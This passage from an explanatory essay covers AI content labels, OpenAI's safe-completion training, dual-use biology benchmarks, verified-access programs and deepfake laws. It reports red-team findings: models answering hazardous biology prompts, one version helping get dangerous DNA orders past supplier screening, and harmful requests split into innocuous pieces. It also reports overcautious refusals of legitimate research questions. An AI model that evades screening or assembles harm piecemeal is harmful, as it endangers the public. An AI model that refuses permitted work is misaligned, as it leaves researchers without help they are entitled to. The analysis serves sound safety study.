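| 1 | Manipulated | Mostly harm | −0.27 |
| 1 | False | Harm | −0.23 |
| 2 | AI-generated | Process | about −0.23 |
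| 2 | Altered | Process | about −0.17 |
| 2 | Misleading | Harm | about −0.21 |
| 2 | Misleading and AI-generated | Both | −0.34 |
| 2 | Misleading and altered | Both | −0.28 |

These effects are modest. If belief followed a bell curve, a change of −0.14 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a change of −0.34 would move them to about the 37th.

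The first experiment suggests that origin labels reduce belief less than harm labels do, although the gap between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second, the plain AI label worked about as well as the plain warning, and participants rated it as more helpful for judging whether the content was true. Many people evidently treat "made with AI" as a sign that something is false.

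Combining the messages reduced belief the most, but by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects of the AI message and the warning simply added together, belief would change by about −0.23 − 0.21 = −0.44, but the measured change was −0.34. The difference of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so it might be chance. The same pattern was clearer when participants rated the image's credibility. A platform that already labels AI images could still reduce belief somewhat further by adding a warning to the misleading ones.

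The AI label had little effect on people's stated willingness to share. It changed by −0.04 in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. The other labels in the first experiment reduced it by about 0.19 on average. In the second, the labels that included the warning reduced it by only about 0.13, so harm labels had a small advantage there. People also share things they find funny or shocking, whether or not they believe them.

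Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could be smaller on a real feed, where people scroll past many posts. Some participants didn't notice the label even with only one post to look at. The experiments took place in 2023, when fewer people were familiar with AI-made images.

The study's main limitation is that it tested labels about origin and potential harm, but none about the poster's intent. It also didn't measure what participants thought of the poster. A useful follow-up would show the same Haifa-style video with a notice such as "the owner of this page misrepresented their identity". This notice might work better than either kind of label, because it would also give people a reason to distrust the page's other posts.

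### True images, missing labels and written arguments

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so the results don't show how an AI label affects an honest post. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels on images also made people less likely to believe *accurate* claims. A charity that illustrates a true story with an AI image may therefore lose credibility for disclosing it. The loss could be worse if a detector wrongly labels a genuine news photograph, because the photograph is real evidence. Labelling only misleading posts avoids most of this problem, but someone has to decide which posts are misleading.

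Missing labels cause the opposite error, since people may assume that an unlabelled picture is real. Suppose that a label reduces belief in a fake by *d*, that the existence of labels raises belief in each unlabelled fake by *g*, and that the platform labels a share *c* of all fakes. Labelling then reduces average belief in fakes only if

*c* > *g* / (*d* + *g*).

If *d* is 0.20, which is close to the experimental results, and *g* is 0.05, which is an invented figure, the platform has to label more than 20% of fakes. That may be achievable for still images that carry a standard signal, but it looks doubtful for deceptive video on a platform that relies on uploaders to disclose that they used AI.

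Labels may have even less effect when the content is text. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed them.

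A photograph probably persuades people by seeming to record an event, so learning that AI made it removes much of its value as evidence. But readers can find a policy argument convincing whoever wrote it. Labeling posts as AI-generated may therefore do little against "AIPasta", the mass posting of reworded versions of one message, and a platform would have to look at the accounts instead.

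## Choosing what an AI model will answer

Platforms judge posts that already exist, and they can investigate the accounts behind them. The developer of an AI model has to decide how the model should respond to requests before anyone sends them. The model then has to answer quickly, often with no information about the user beyond what they have typed.

The difficult cases are *dual-use requests*, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, either an installer or a burglar might ask how burglar alarms fail. The developer can train the model to classify these requests by intent, judging what the user seems to want and helping anyone who seems honest. Or it can train the model to classify them by the output they would produce, leaving out details that would be dangerous if a malicious user had them. OpenAI moved from the first approach towards the second when it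 released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it published a comparison of the two.

### Refusal training

OpenAI trained its earlier models with *refusal training*, which teaches a model to either answer a request in full or decline it. This works well when a request is obviously malicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how it can fail when the purpose is unclear. They sent o3, a refusal-trained model, two requests for the same calculations about igniting a firework material from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 replied with numbers and a list of parts. The second opened by asking how to light the material at a distance. In its written reasoning, o3 classified this as help with an explosive device, and it refused in one sentence.

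Neither request mentioned a purpose. Yuan and colleagues label the second one malicious, but a technician preparing a display could easily have typed it. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, o3 "over-rotates on intent". But o3 had classified the wording, which is the easiest part of a request for a malicious user to change. An honest user has no reason to choose words carefully and may get a refusal by accident.

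A single message contains little evidence of intent. AI companies' misuse reports draw on account records, but a model answering a new user's first question has no such records to use. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their own intent labels are subjective for requests like "exploit this buffer overflow", which could come from a criminal or a student on a security course.

### Safe-completion training

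OpenAI's replacement, *safe-completion training*, has two stages. In the first, the developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, but without the policy attached, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples teach it to choose between three response modes:

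| Mode | When the model should use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless | A full answer |
| Safe-completion | The policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright | General guidance without working instructions |
| Refusal with redirection | The model can't safely help with any part | A polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives |

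In the second stage, the model writes answers and other models score them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both from 0 to 1, and its reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose one answer gives a would-be bomb-maker nearly everything they need and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0.09. A more general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety earns 0.6. Averaging the scores instead would give the dangerous answer a reward of 0.5.

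A curt refusal also scores badly. If it gets 1.0 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, its overall score is 0.1, hardly more than the dangerous answer's. A refusal that includes an explanation and a useful suggestion can score higher, because the helpfulness score also covers indirect help.

The formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, so it can favor a less safe answer if that answer is more helpful, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.72 overall, which beats a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness. A severe or definite violation scores 0 for safety and therefore 0 overall, but borderline answers get safety scores in between. How cautious the model becomes therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls as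 answers get riskier.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions to whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but it may not coach someone in stealing a car.

Intent still matters in one situation, when the user states a harmful aim. If a user says "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. This exception is sensible because a stated aim is much better evidence than a suspicious phrase, but it applies only to people who announce what they are planning.

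GPT-5 declined to give the numbers when it received the engineering version of the firework request. It referred the user to safety codes and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with the users' identities removed. A model labelled each request benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone. Each model under test answered every request four times, and automated graders scored the answers.

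"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions: Toward Output-Centric Safety Training" compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in whether they were trained on refusals or safe-completions. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the training method.

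| Measure | Controlled pair: change with safe-completion | Production pair: GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, benign requests | About the same | Higher |
| Safety, dual-use requests | Higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Safety, malicious requests | About the same overall | 10 percentage points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers (scale of 1 to 4) | Small gains on benign and dual-use requests; more than 1 point on malicious ones | Higher for all three |
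| Share of answers that people rated safe | 90%, up from 87% | 90%, compared with 85% |
| How often people found its answer more helpful | 53%, compared with 30% for the refusal-trained model | 56%, compared with 32% |

The improvement on dual-use requests in the controlled pair is the best evidence that judging the answer works better when intent is unclear. The large gain on malicious requests in the production pair probably comes more from GPT-5's other improvements, because the controlled pair shows almost no such gain.

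Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, and much of that gain came from replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer suggestions. The graders scored only safe answers for helpfulness, giving 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to a partial answer or a useful alternative.

In the controlled pair, safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and think the extra failures were probably less severe. Some decline would not be surprising, because a model that attempts a partly helpful answer has more chances to include too much than one that refuses. The decline is a reason to keep plain refusals where the intent is obvious.

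A separate test used 620 biology requests, some of which looked dangerous but were harmless. When o3 gave an unsafe answer, the potential harm was moderate or high 42.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These are shares of the unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model gave one. They also come from the production pair. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one on these requests and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

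The human ratings are a useful check because an automated grader applying OpenAI's policy could favour a model trained on that policy. For 2,000 requests about illegal activity, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing OpenAI's policy or which model wrote each answer. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. Reviewers also usually preferred the safe-completion model when weighing safety and helpfulness together.

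### Does rewording still work?

If a model judges the content of its answer, rephrasing the request should have little effect on whether the answer is safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 models from several developers. It used 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. On average, a model answered all five dual-use wordings safely in 53% of the sets. In 21% every answer was unsafe, and in 25% the result depended on the wording.

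Few of these models came from OpenAI, so the averages don't measure the effect of safe-completion training. GPT-5.4, which had that training, got the best overall score for being helpful without being unsafe, but that score was only 0.56 out of 1. Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of answer would be appropriate for the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4 often correctly chose a more cautious answer than the one it had given. Its unsafe answers came less from misclassifying requests than from failing to apply the classification while writing.

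The study's results also suggest that general answers may not be a safe compromise. Answers that stayed on the risky topic but avoided specifics were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail were unsafe 19% of the time. GPT-5's offer to draft questions for the firework supplier is an example of this approach.

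These rates show that leaving out step-by-step instructions is not enough to make an answer safe. An explanation of why a safeguard fails can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. The rates don't prove that vague answers are worse than specific ones, because the models may have given vaguer answers to the most dangerous requests.

The requests were synthetic, and a single AI model graded the answers. On dual-use requests, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3, while a typical individual human's scores differed by 0.56. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between general and redirected answers.

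### Harmless pieces

Judging each answer separately also misses harm that comes from combining several answers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone trying to change a virus to escape the immune system. A model would refuse an open request for help with the second project, but might answer a series of ordinary questions whose answers together provide much the same help.

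OpenAI's reward doesn't prevent a model from answering a harmful request that a user has split into safer-looking questions. If each of five answers scores 0.95 for safety, the model earns nearly the full reward for each, even if one answer containing all five would have scored close to zero. Assessing the whole conversation helps, but a user can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

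A strict developer has little control over other companies' models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 hazardous biology prompts that general users shouldn't get answers to. The most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did not reliably refuse 379 of them. The test measured whether a model supplied what the user asked for. It didn't check whether the information was correct or would work in a laboratory, so the results don't show how much damage a user could do.

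### Experts who can't get answers

The same caution can deny legitimate experts the details they need. GPT-5's reply would not help a licensed firework technician much if they already had the manual and wanted to check a calculation. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes a question about a chemical treatment that breaks open human cells in patient samples to help identify microbes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights all answered, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question scored the best downloadable model's answer at 85%. This is only one question, but the refusal inconvenienced a researcher without keeping the information from anyone.

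BioTIER measures the problem more systematically by dividing its 542 prompts into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | 249 | No general user; specially vetted biosecurity experts only for testing safeguards |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Verified researchers |
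| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two tiers, more than any other model in the study, but answered only 76.3% of the prompts in the third. Most of its unnecessary refusals were of harmless questions close to the dangerous topics. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the third tier, but many of those models refused few of the dangerous prompts.

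Developers can sometimes loosen a model's safeguards without losing much safety. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, found a similar change in Opus 5.5. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of third-tier prompts that it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. The difference came from classifiers, separate filtering software that can block a request or an answer whatever the model itself would do. Many of the earlier blocks evidently hadn't improved safety.

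Even a perfect content classifier couldn't handle BioTIER's middle tier, because the right response depends on who is asking. A model that can't distinguish verified researchers from other users will give one group the wrong response.

### Why verification can help

A simple calculation shows how content and intent both affect the decision. Let *B* be the benefit when a legitimate user gets a detailed answer, *H* the harm when a malicious user gets it, and *m* the share of people asking who are malicious. Answering in full does more good than harm if

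(1 − *m*)*B* > *mH*, which is the same as *m* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose the benefit *B* of answering a benign person in full is 1, the harm *H* of answering a malicious person in full is 10,000, and one person in 5,000 is malicious. The average benefit is about 1 and the average harm is 10,000 / 5,000 = 2, so the model shouldn't answer in full. Safe-completion training addresses this problem by changing the content of the answer. If leaving out the details halves the benefit but reduces *H* to 10, the average benefit is about 0.5 and the average harm is 0.002, so the restricted answer is clearly worth giving.

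Verification changes *m* instead. Suppose it keeps out 90% of malicious users and 20% of legitimate ones, who can't or won't complete it. About one verified user in 40,000 is then malicious, so the average harm falls to 0.25 and a full answer becomes worthwhile. But if *H* were a million, the average harm would still be 25, and no realistic check would be good enough. This is a reason to restrict the most dangerous information even for people with good credentials.

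These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *m*, so a developer working from a threat model would probably focus on *H*.

Wybitul proposes combining the two kinds of classification. The system would sort each answer into a content category, then check whether the user has the credentials for it. Basic biology would be open to everyone, a moderately risky laboratory method might require an identity check, and riskier material might require a biosafety certificate. Existing identity services cost less than $2 per user.

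If a verification scheme covers only requests that the model would otherwise refuse, it can only help legitimate users. Stopping people from combining harmless answers into something harmful burdens users more, because the developer has to restrict some answers that are currently open to everyone. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The burden would fall heavily on a few people, though, including researchers in countries that don't issue the certificates. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

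### Verified access in 2026

OpenAI now runs programmes like this for security and biology. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software. Users in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on some security tasks.

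OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". The contract also gives customers a financial reason to watch their own staff, which OpenAI can't do as well from outside. If someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover other people's losses, without the usual limits on its liability.

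Access for biology goes mainly to organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its mainline models for biology and offers a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application. It launched GPT-Rosalind for selected business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September and announced sponsored access for academic labs in October.

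OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind much more by who the user is than by what the answer contains. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and uses vetted access as the main safeguard. Applicants must show a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, good research oversight and the ability to control who uses it. Unlike with its flagship models, OpenAI doesn't use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model writes them. It looks for misuse afterwards, including work that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose, and can restrict or withdraw access.

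Comparing use with an approved purpose is a practical way to take intent into account. The customer has declared an aim, so OpenAI can check later requests against it instead of guessing a stranger's aim from one message. A vaccine company that started asking how to evade safety checks on DNA orders would stand out, even if each question had an innocent explanation.

Credentials don't establish intent. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An approved organisation can also employ someone malicious or have its password stolen. OpenAI therefore still trains GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

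An outside test shows why that last safeguard needs checking separately. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. In one task described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model had to help get dangerous DNA orders past DNA suppliers' screening. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with the full set of safeguards had refused every request throughout, so testing only the public product would have missed the problem. The problem could have mattered for verified users, because a developer may switch classifiers off for them.

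In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This resembles the redirection that worked well in Uppaal and colleagues' test, but SecureBio points out that a user could apply the same method to a dangerous sequence. Switching to a harmless task is safer only if its solution can't be used for the dangerous one.

There is less evidence on how well the vetting works. OpenAI's June system card reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, so approved scientists seem to get a more useful model. The card doesn't report how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how many legitimate researchers gave up, or how much misuse it found among approved customers. Those figures would show whether verification separates people by intent or mainly by the size of their organisation.

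## Writing laws on deepfakes: the output, consent or purpose

A company that vets its users can withdraw access as soon as it suspects bad intent, but a prosecutor whose case depends on bad intent has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone writing a law on deepfakes therefore has to decide which facts a prosecutor should have to prove.

The law can depend on a property of the output, such as whether a picture looks like a real photograph, or on the defendant's purpose. Laws on sexual images add a third test, which is whether the person depicted consented to the particular act of taking, making or sharing the image. This test is separate from the other two, because one copy of a picture may be shared with permission and an identical copy without it, and someone can share an image without consent for any reason. For most of these offences, the defendant's state of mind still matters, but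 only on whether they reasonably believed there was consent.

### Sharing intimate images in England and Wales

From 2015 until January 2024, sharing a private sexual image without consent was a specific offence in England and Wales only if the sharer intended to distress the person shown. The offence also excluded images that someone had altered to make them sexual, so it didn't cover deepfakes, even when the sharer intended to cause distress.

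In the summary of its report *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, gave two reasons for dropping the intent requirement. People share intimate images for many other reasons, including money, social status and a laugh. Intent is also hard to prove, so someone could admit to sharing an image without consent and still escape prosecution. In the consultation, more than 300 people and organisations supported an offence that ignored motive.

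The Commission used intent only to define a more serious tier of offences. It explained that this tier reflects how blameworthy the offender is, and that the harm to victims is not directly related to the motive. A heavier sentence for intentional cruelty is therefore not evidence that intent predicts how severe the harm is. But the Commission based its view of harm on its consultation, not on a statistical test.

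Parliament adopted this structure in the Online Safety Act 2023, which added four offences to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*:

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove, besides the deliberate act | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing without consent | No consent, and no reasonable belief in it | 6 months |
| Sharing to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | No consent, and that intention | 2 years |
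| Sharing for sexual gratification | No consent, no reasonable belief in it, and that purpose | 2 years |
| Threatening to share | Intention to make the victim, or someone who knows them, fear that the threat will be carried out, or recklessness about it | 2 years |

The offences cover any image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, whether it is a photograph, a deepfake or a skilled manual edit. If a jury accepts that the defendant shared the image without consent but isn't sure of the motive, it can convict on the basic offence instead.

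Purpose still matters to the basic offence, because having a reasonable excuse is a defence. The Commission's examples include preventing crime, providing medical treatment and revealing something in the public interest. The defendant has to prove the excuse, which makes prosecution easier than if the prosecutor had to disprove every possible good motive.

### Charges before and after the change

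The Law Commission's impact assessment cites figures from 34 police forces, which recorded at least 28,201 reports of the old offence between April 2015 and December 2021. Only 6.2% led to a charge or a court summons.

Cases that reached court succeeded far more often. The assessment records 1,095 prosecutions in magistrates' courts from 2017 to 2021, with 808 convictions there and another 177 cases sent to the Crown Court for trial. Most reports therefore failed before anyone had to prove intent in court. Police and prosecutors may still have dropped cases because they expected that they could not prove intent, and the barristers' chambers 5KBW notes a view that the intent requirement was an important cause of the low prosecution figures.

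If it was, removing it should have helped. Jones, in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, collected newer figures for the domestic abuse charity Refuge from 25 police forces:

| Year ending | Recorded offences | Charges | Share charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 4,058 | 236 | 5.8% |
| June 2025 | 5,151 | 233 | 4.5% |

The number of charges hardly changed, even though the second year came entirely after the reform. This comparison doesn't isolate the reform's effect, because police also began recording threats more consistently in 2024, which increased the number of recorded offences, and charges might have fallen without the new law.

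The reasons cases fail suggest motive was never the main obstacle. Between July 2021 and February 2026, the 25 forces recorded 21,905 offences. In 6,848, police had identified a suspect but the victim withdrew or couldn't support the case. In another 5,417, the victim supported the case but there were problems with the evidence. Even if all the evidence problems had been about motive, they would account for only about a quarter of the offences. Jones also describes officers who blamed victims or were slow to seize suspects' devices, and a consent-based offence doesn't fix either problem.

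Dropping intent may also have created a problem with time limits. Only magistrates can try the basic offence, and prosecutors normally have six months to start such a case, which a slow investigation can easily use up. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the limit to up to three years, but the extension had not taken effect by July 2026.

None of these figures shows how many cases involved deepfakes. A minister says in Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* that the government doesn't hold central data on sexual deepfakes. The offence treats real and fake images alike, which is sensible for prosecution, but it means police have no legal need to record which kind they are dealing with, and this makes AI harms harder to count.

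### Making an image without sharing it

The Law Commission advised against criminalising merely creating a sexual deepfake of an adult, because it thought most of the harm came from sharing the image or threatening to share it. Ministers later disagreed, and at first they returned to a test of intent. Their draft offence of January 2025 applied only if the creator intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for the purpose of sexual gratification. The maximum penalty was a fine.

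According to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025), the justice minister Lord Ponsonby introduced the draft at its first debate but said he would withdraw it, and promised a replacement based on consent with "no additional intent element". Baroness Owen, who had campaigned for this, argued that creating a sexual deepfake without consent is abuse whatever the motive, which would mean the harm begins before anyone shares the image. She also described the fear of women who find their clothed photos on sites dedicated to abuse and know that a sexual version could appear at any moment.

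The resulting offence, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, has applied since 6 February 2026. The prosecution must show that the defendant intentionally created an image that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Asking someone else to create such an image is a separate offence, even if nobody creates it and wherever in the world the person asked is.

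Both offences allow a defence of reasonable excuse, which the Act doesn't define. Ministers considered the defence necessary to protect free expression. In a May 2025 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Cash, a long-standing free speech campaigner, had some sympathy with this view but worried that the defence was too broad. Courts will have to decide whether satire or art can qualify, and the government must publish a review of the defence within two years of the offences taking effect.

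### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, whether real or fake. It defines a fake, or "digital forgery", as an image, made with any technology, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from an authentic one. The definition covers Photoshop as well as AI, so it is based on the image's content rather than its origin. It excludes crude fakes and, arguably, might also exclude realistic ones with a prominent AI label.

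For these fakes, the conditions depend on the age of the person shown:

| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person did not consent to publication | Not a condition |
| Content | Not something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and not a matter of public concern | No equivalent conditions |
| Intent or harm | The publisher intended harm, *or* publication caused it | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
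| Maximum prison term | 2 years | 3 years |

Under the American law, when the victim is an adult, a prosecutor who can't establish the publisher's motive can rely on the psychological, financial or reputational damage to the victim. The Law Commission had rejected requiring proof of harm in England and Wales because it would create problems of evidence and burden victims. Both approaches avoid the need to prove intent, but the American one places a greater burden on the victim.

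The condition about public concern is probably meant to help the law survive a free speech challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that speech on matters of public concern generally gets more constitutional protection than speech on private ones. The condition about public exposure is more troubling, because it could let a person's past work override their refusal to consent now. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that one reading of it would deny sex workers and adult content creators any protection because they have shared intimate content before.

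The offence for minors depends entirely on the publisher's purpose. The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography under other federal law, so the offence mostly covers nudity that isn't sexually explicit. Intent then separates a fake meant to humiliate a classmate from a harmless family photo. English law can make the same distinction without intent. Its new offence of taking intimate images, which was also not in force by July 2026, exempts relatives and family friends who take the kind of picture of a child that such people ordinarily take.

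The Act's removal rule doesn't involve intent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, who must state a good-faith belief that publication was not consensual. A lower standard is reasonable because losing a post is much less serious than going to prison. But a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith isn't liable for the mistake, so it has little incentive to check whether a request is honest.

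### Election deepfakes in California

Laws on political deepfakes can't easily rely on consent, because candidates don't get to approve what people say about them. California passed two such laws in 2024, after the YouTuber Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video with altered audio of Kamala Harris. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who distributed deceptive election media, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025.

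AB 2839 covered digitally altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects or to undermine confidence in an election. It also required malice, meaning the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The law failed even though it tested the content, the likely harm and the distributor's knowledge.

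In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. But because the law singled out speech by its content, the state also had to show that it had used the least restrictive means, and it hadn't. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

The harm test added to the law's problems because it made a fake that damaged a candidate unlawful but not an equally deceptive fake that flattered one. The judge called that kind of distinction the essence of viewpoint discrimination. Narrowing a deepfake law to the cases that seem most harmful can therefore make it harder to defend.

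California argued that fakes meant to deceive voters cause legal harm. The judge replied that intending to "deceive and manipulate" isn't enough. Fraud is punishable because somebody relied on the lie and was harmed, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. When the judge first blocked the law, the free speech scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed very sceptical of restricting "even knowing falsehoods" in campaigns.

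A knowledge or purpose requirement still helps a law, because it protects people who share a fake by mistake. But under the judge's reasoning in *Kohls*, the law must also require a concrete injury. The law behind the FCC's fine for the New Hampshire robocall was much narrower, because it covers only misleading caller ID. *Kohls* is only one district court's decision, and judges elsewhere may disagree.

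AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format, so satirists had to weaken the joke to qualify. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the judge found the law both censored speech and compelled it.

A federal judge struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge didn't rule on the free speech arguments, and Legal Newsline notes that the ruling applied only to X and the video site Rumble. Changing the law's intent requirement would not have resolved the conflict with Section 230. Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes, so a federal removal rule like the Take It Down Act's is less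 vulnerable to this kind of challenge.

### Labelling rules in the EU, China and India

A label restricts speech less than a ban does, so labelling laws can cover far more material without asking what anyone intended. The three largest schemes define that material differently:

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures | India's amended IT rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
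| What needs a label | AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic; also some text | AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes: hidden labels in the file, plus visible or audible ones where the content could mislead the public | Images, audio and video that someone made or altered by computer, that appear real, and that people would probably take for a real person or event |
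| Main exceptions | A less intrusive label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work; text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for; authorised crime investigation | The provider can omit the visible label if the user asks, accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps a record | Routine editing in good faith that doesn't change the meaning; good-faith documents, teaching and research materials; accessibility improvements |

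China's labelling rule depends most closely on whether content was made with AI. India's depends most closely on what the content shows, because its wording covers conventional software as well as AI. The EU's rule applies only if content was made with AI and looks misleading. A looped clip edited by hand, like the one of President Biden that Meta's Oversight Board considered, would therefore need no label in China or the EU but might need one in India.

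These laws treat satire differently. Suppose someone makes a realistic AI video of a finance minister burning banknotes. In the EU, the maker can use a discreet label if the satire is evident to the audience. The Chinese and Indian rules have no general exception for satire, so the maker would need an ordinary label in both countries, unless the video was too absurd for anyone to mistake for real.

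California's exemption failed partly because it required so much labelling from satirists. The EU has tried to avoid that problem by allowing labels that do not interfere with the work.

India's rules refer directly to the maker's good faith. For routine editing, this condition probably adds little, because an edit must also leave the meaning unchanged, and few dishonest edits would pass that test. Good faith matters more for documents, because a sample invoice in an accounting course can look identical to a forged one and differ only in its purpose.

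In China's measures, purpose matters mainly in the ban on *maliciously* deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels. Limiting the ban to malicious acts makes sense because the system relies on marks in files, and ordinary software often strips metadata by accident. An investigator who finds an unlabelled AI video in China still has to work out whether somebody removed the label deliberately.

### Grok and whose intent counts

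These laws mostly assume that one person makes or shares a fake. In January 2026, reports emerged that people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress real people in photographs. Users could make the request in a public reply, and Grok's account would post the result in the same thread. Each image involved at least three parties: the user who requested it; the developer, xAI, which had built a model that would produce it; and the platform, which showed it to everyone else.

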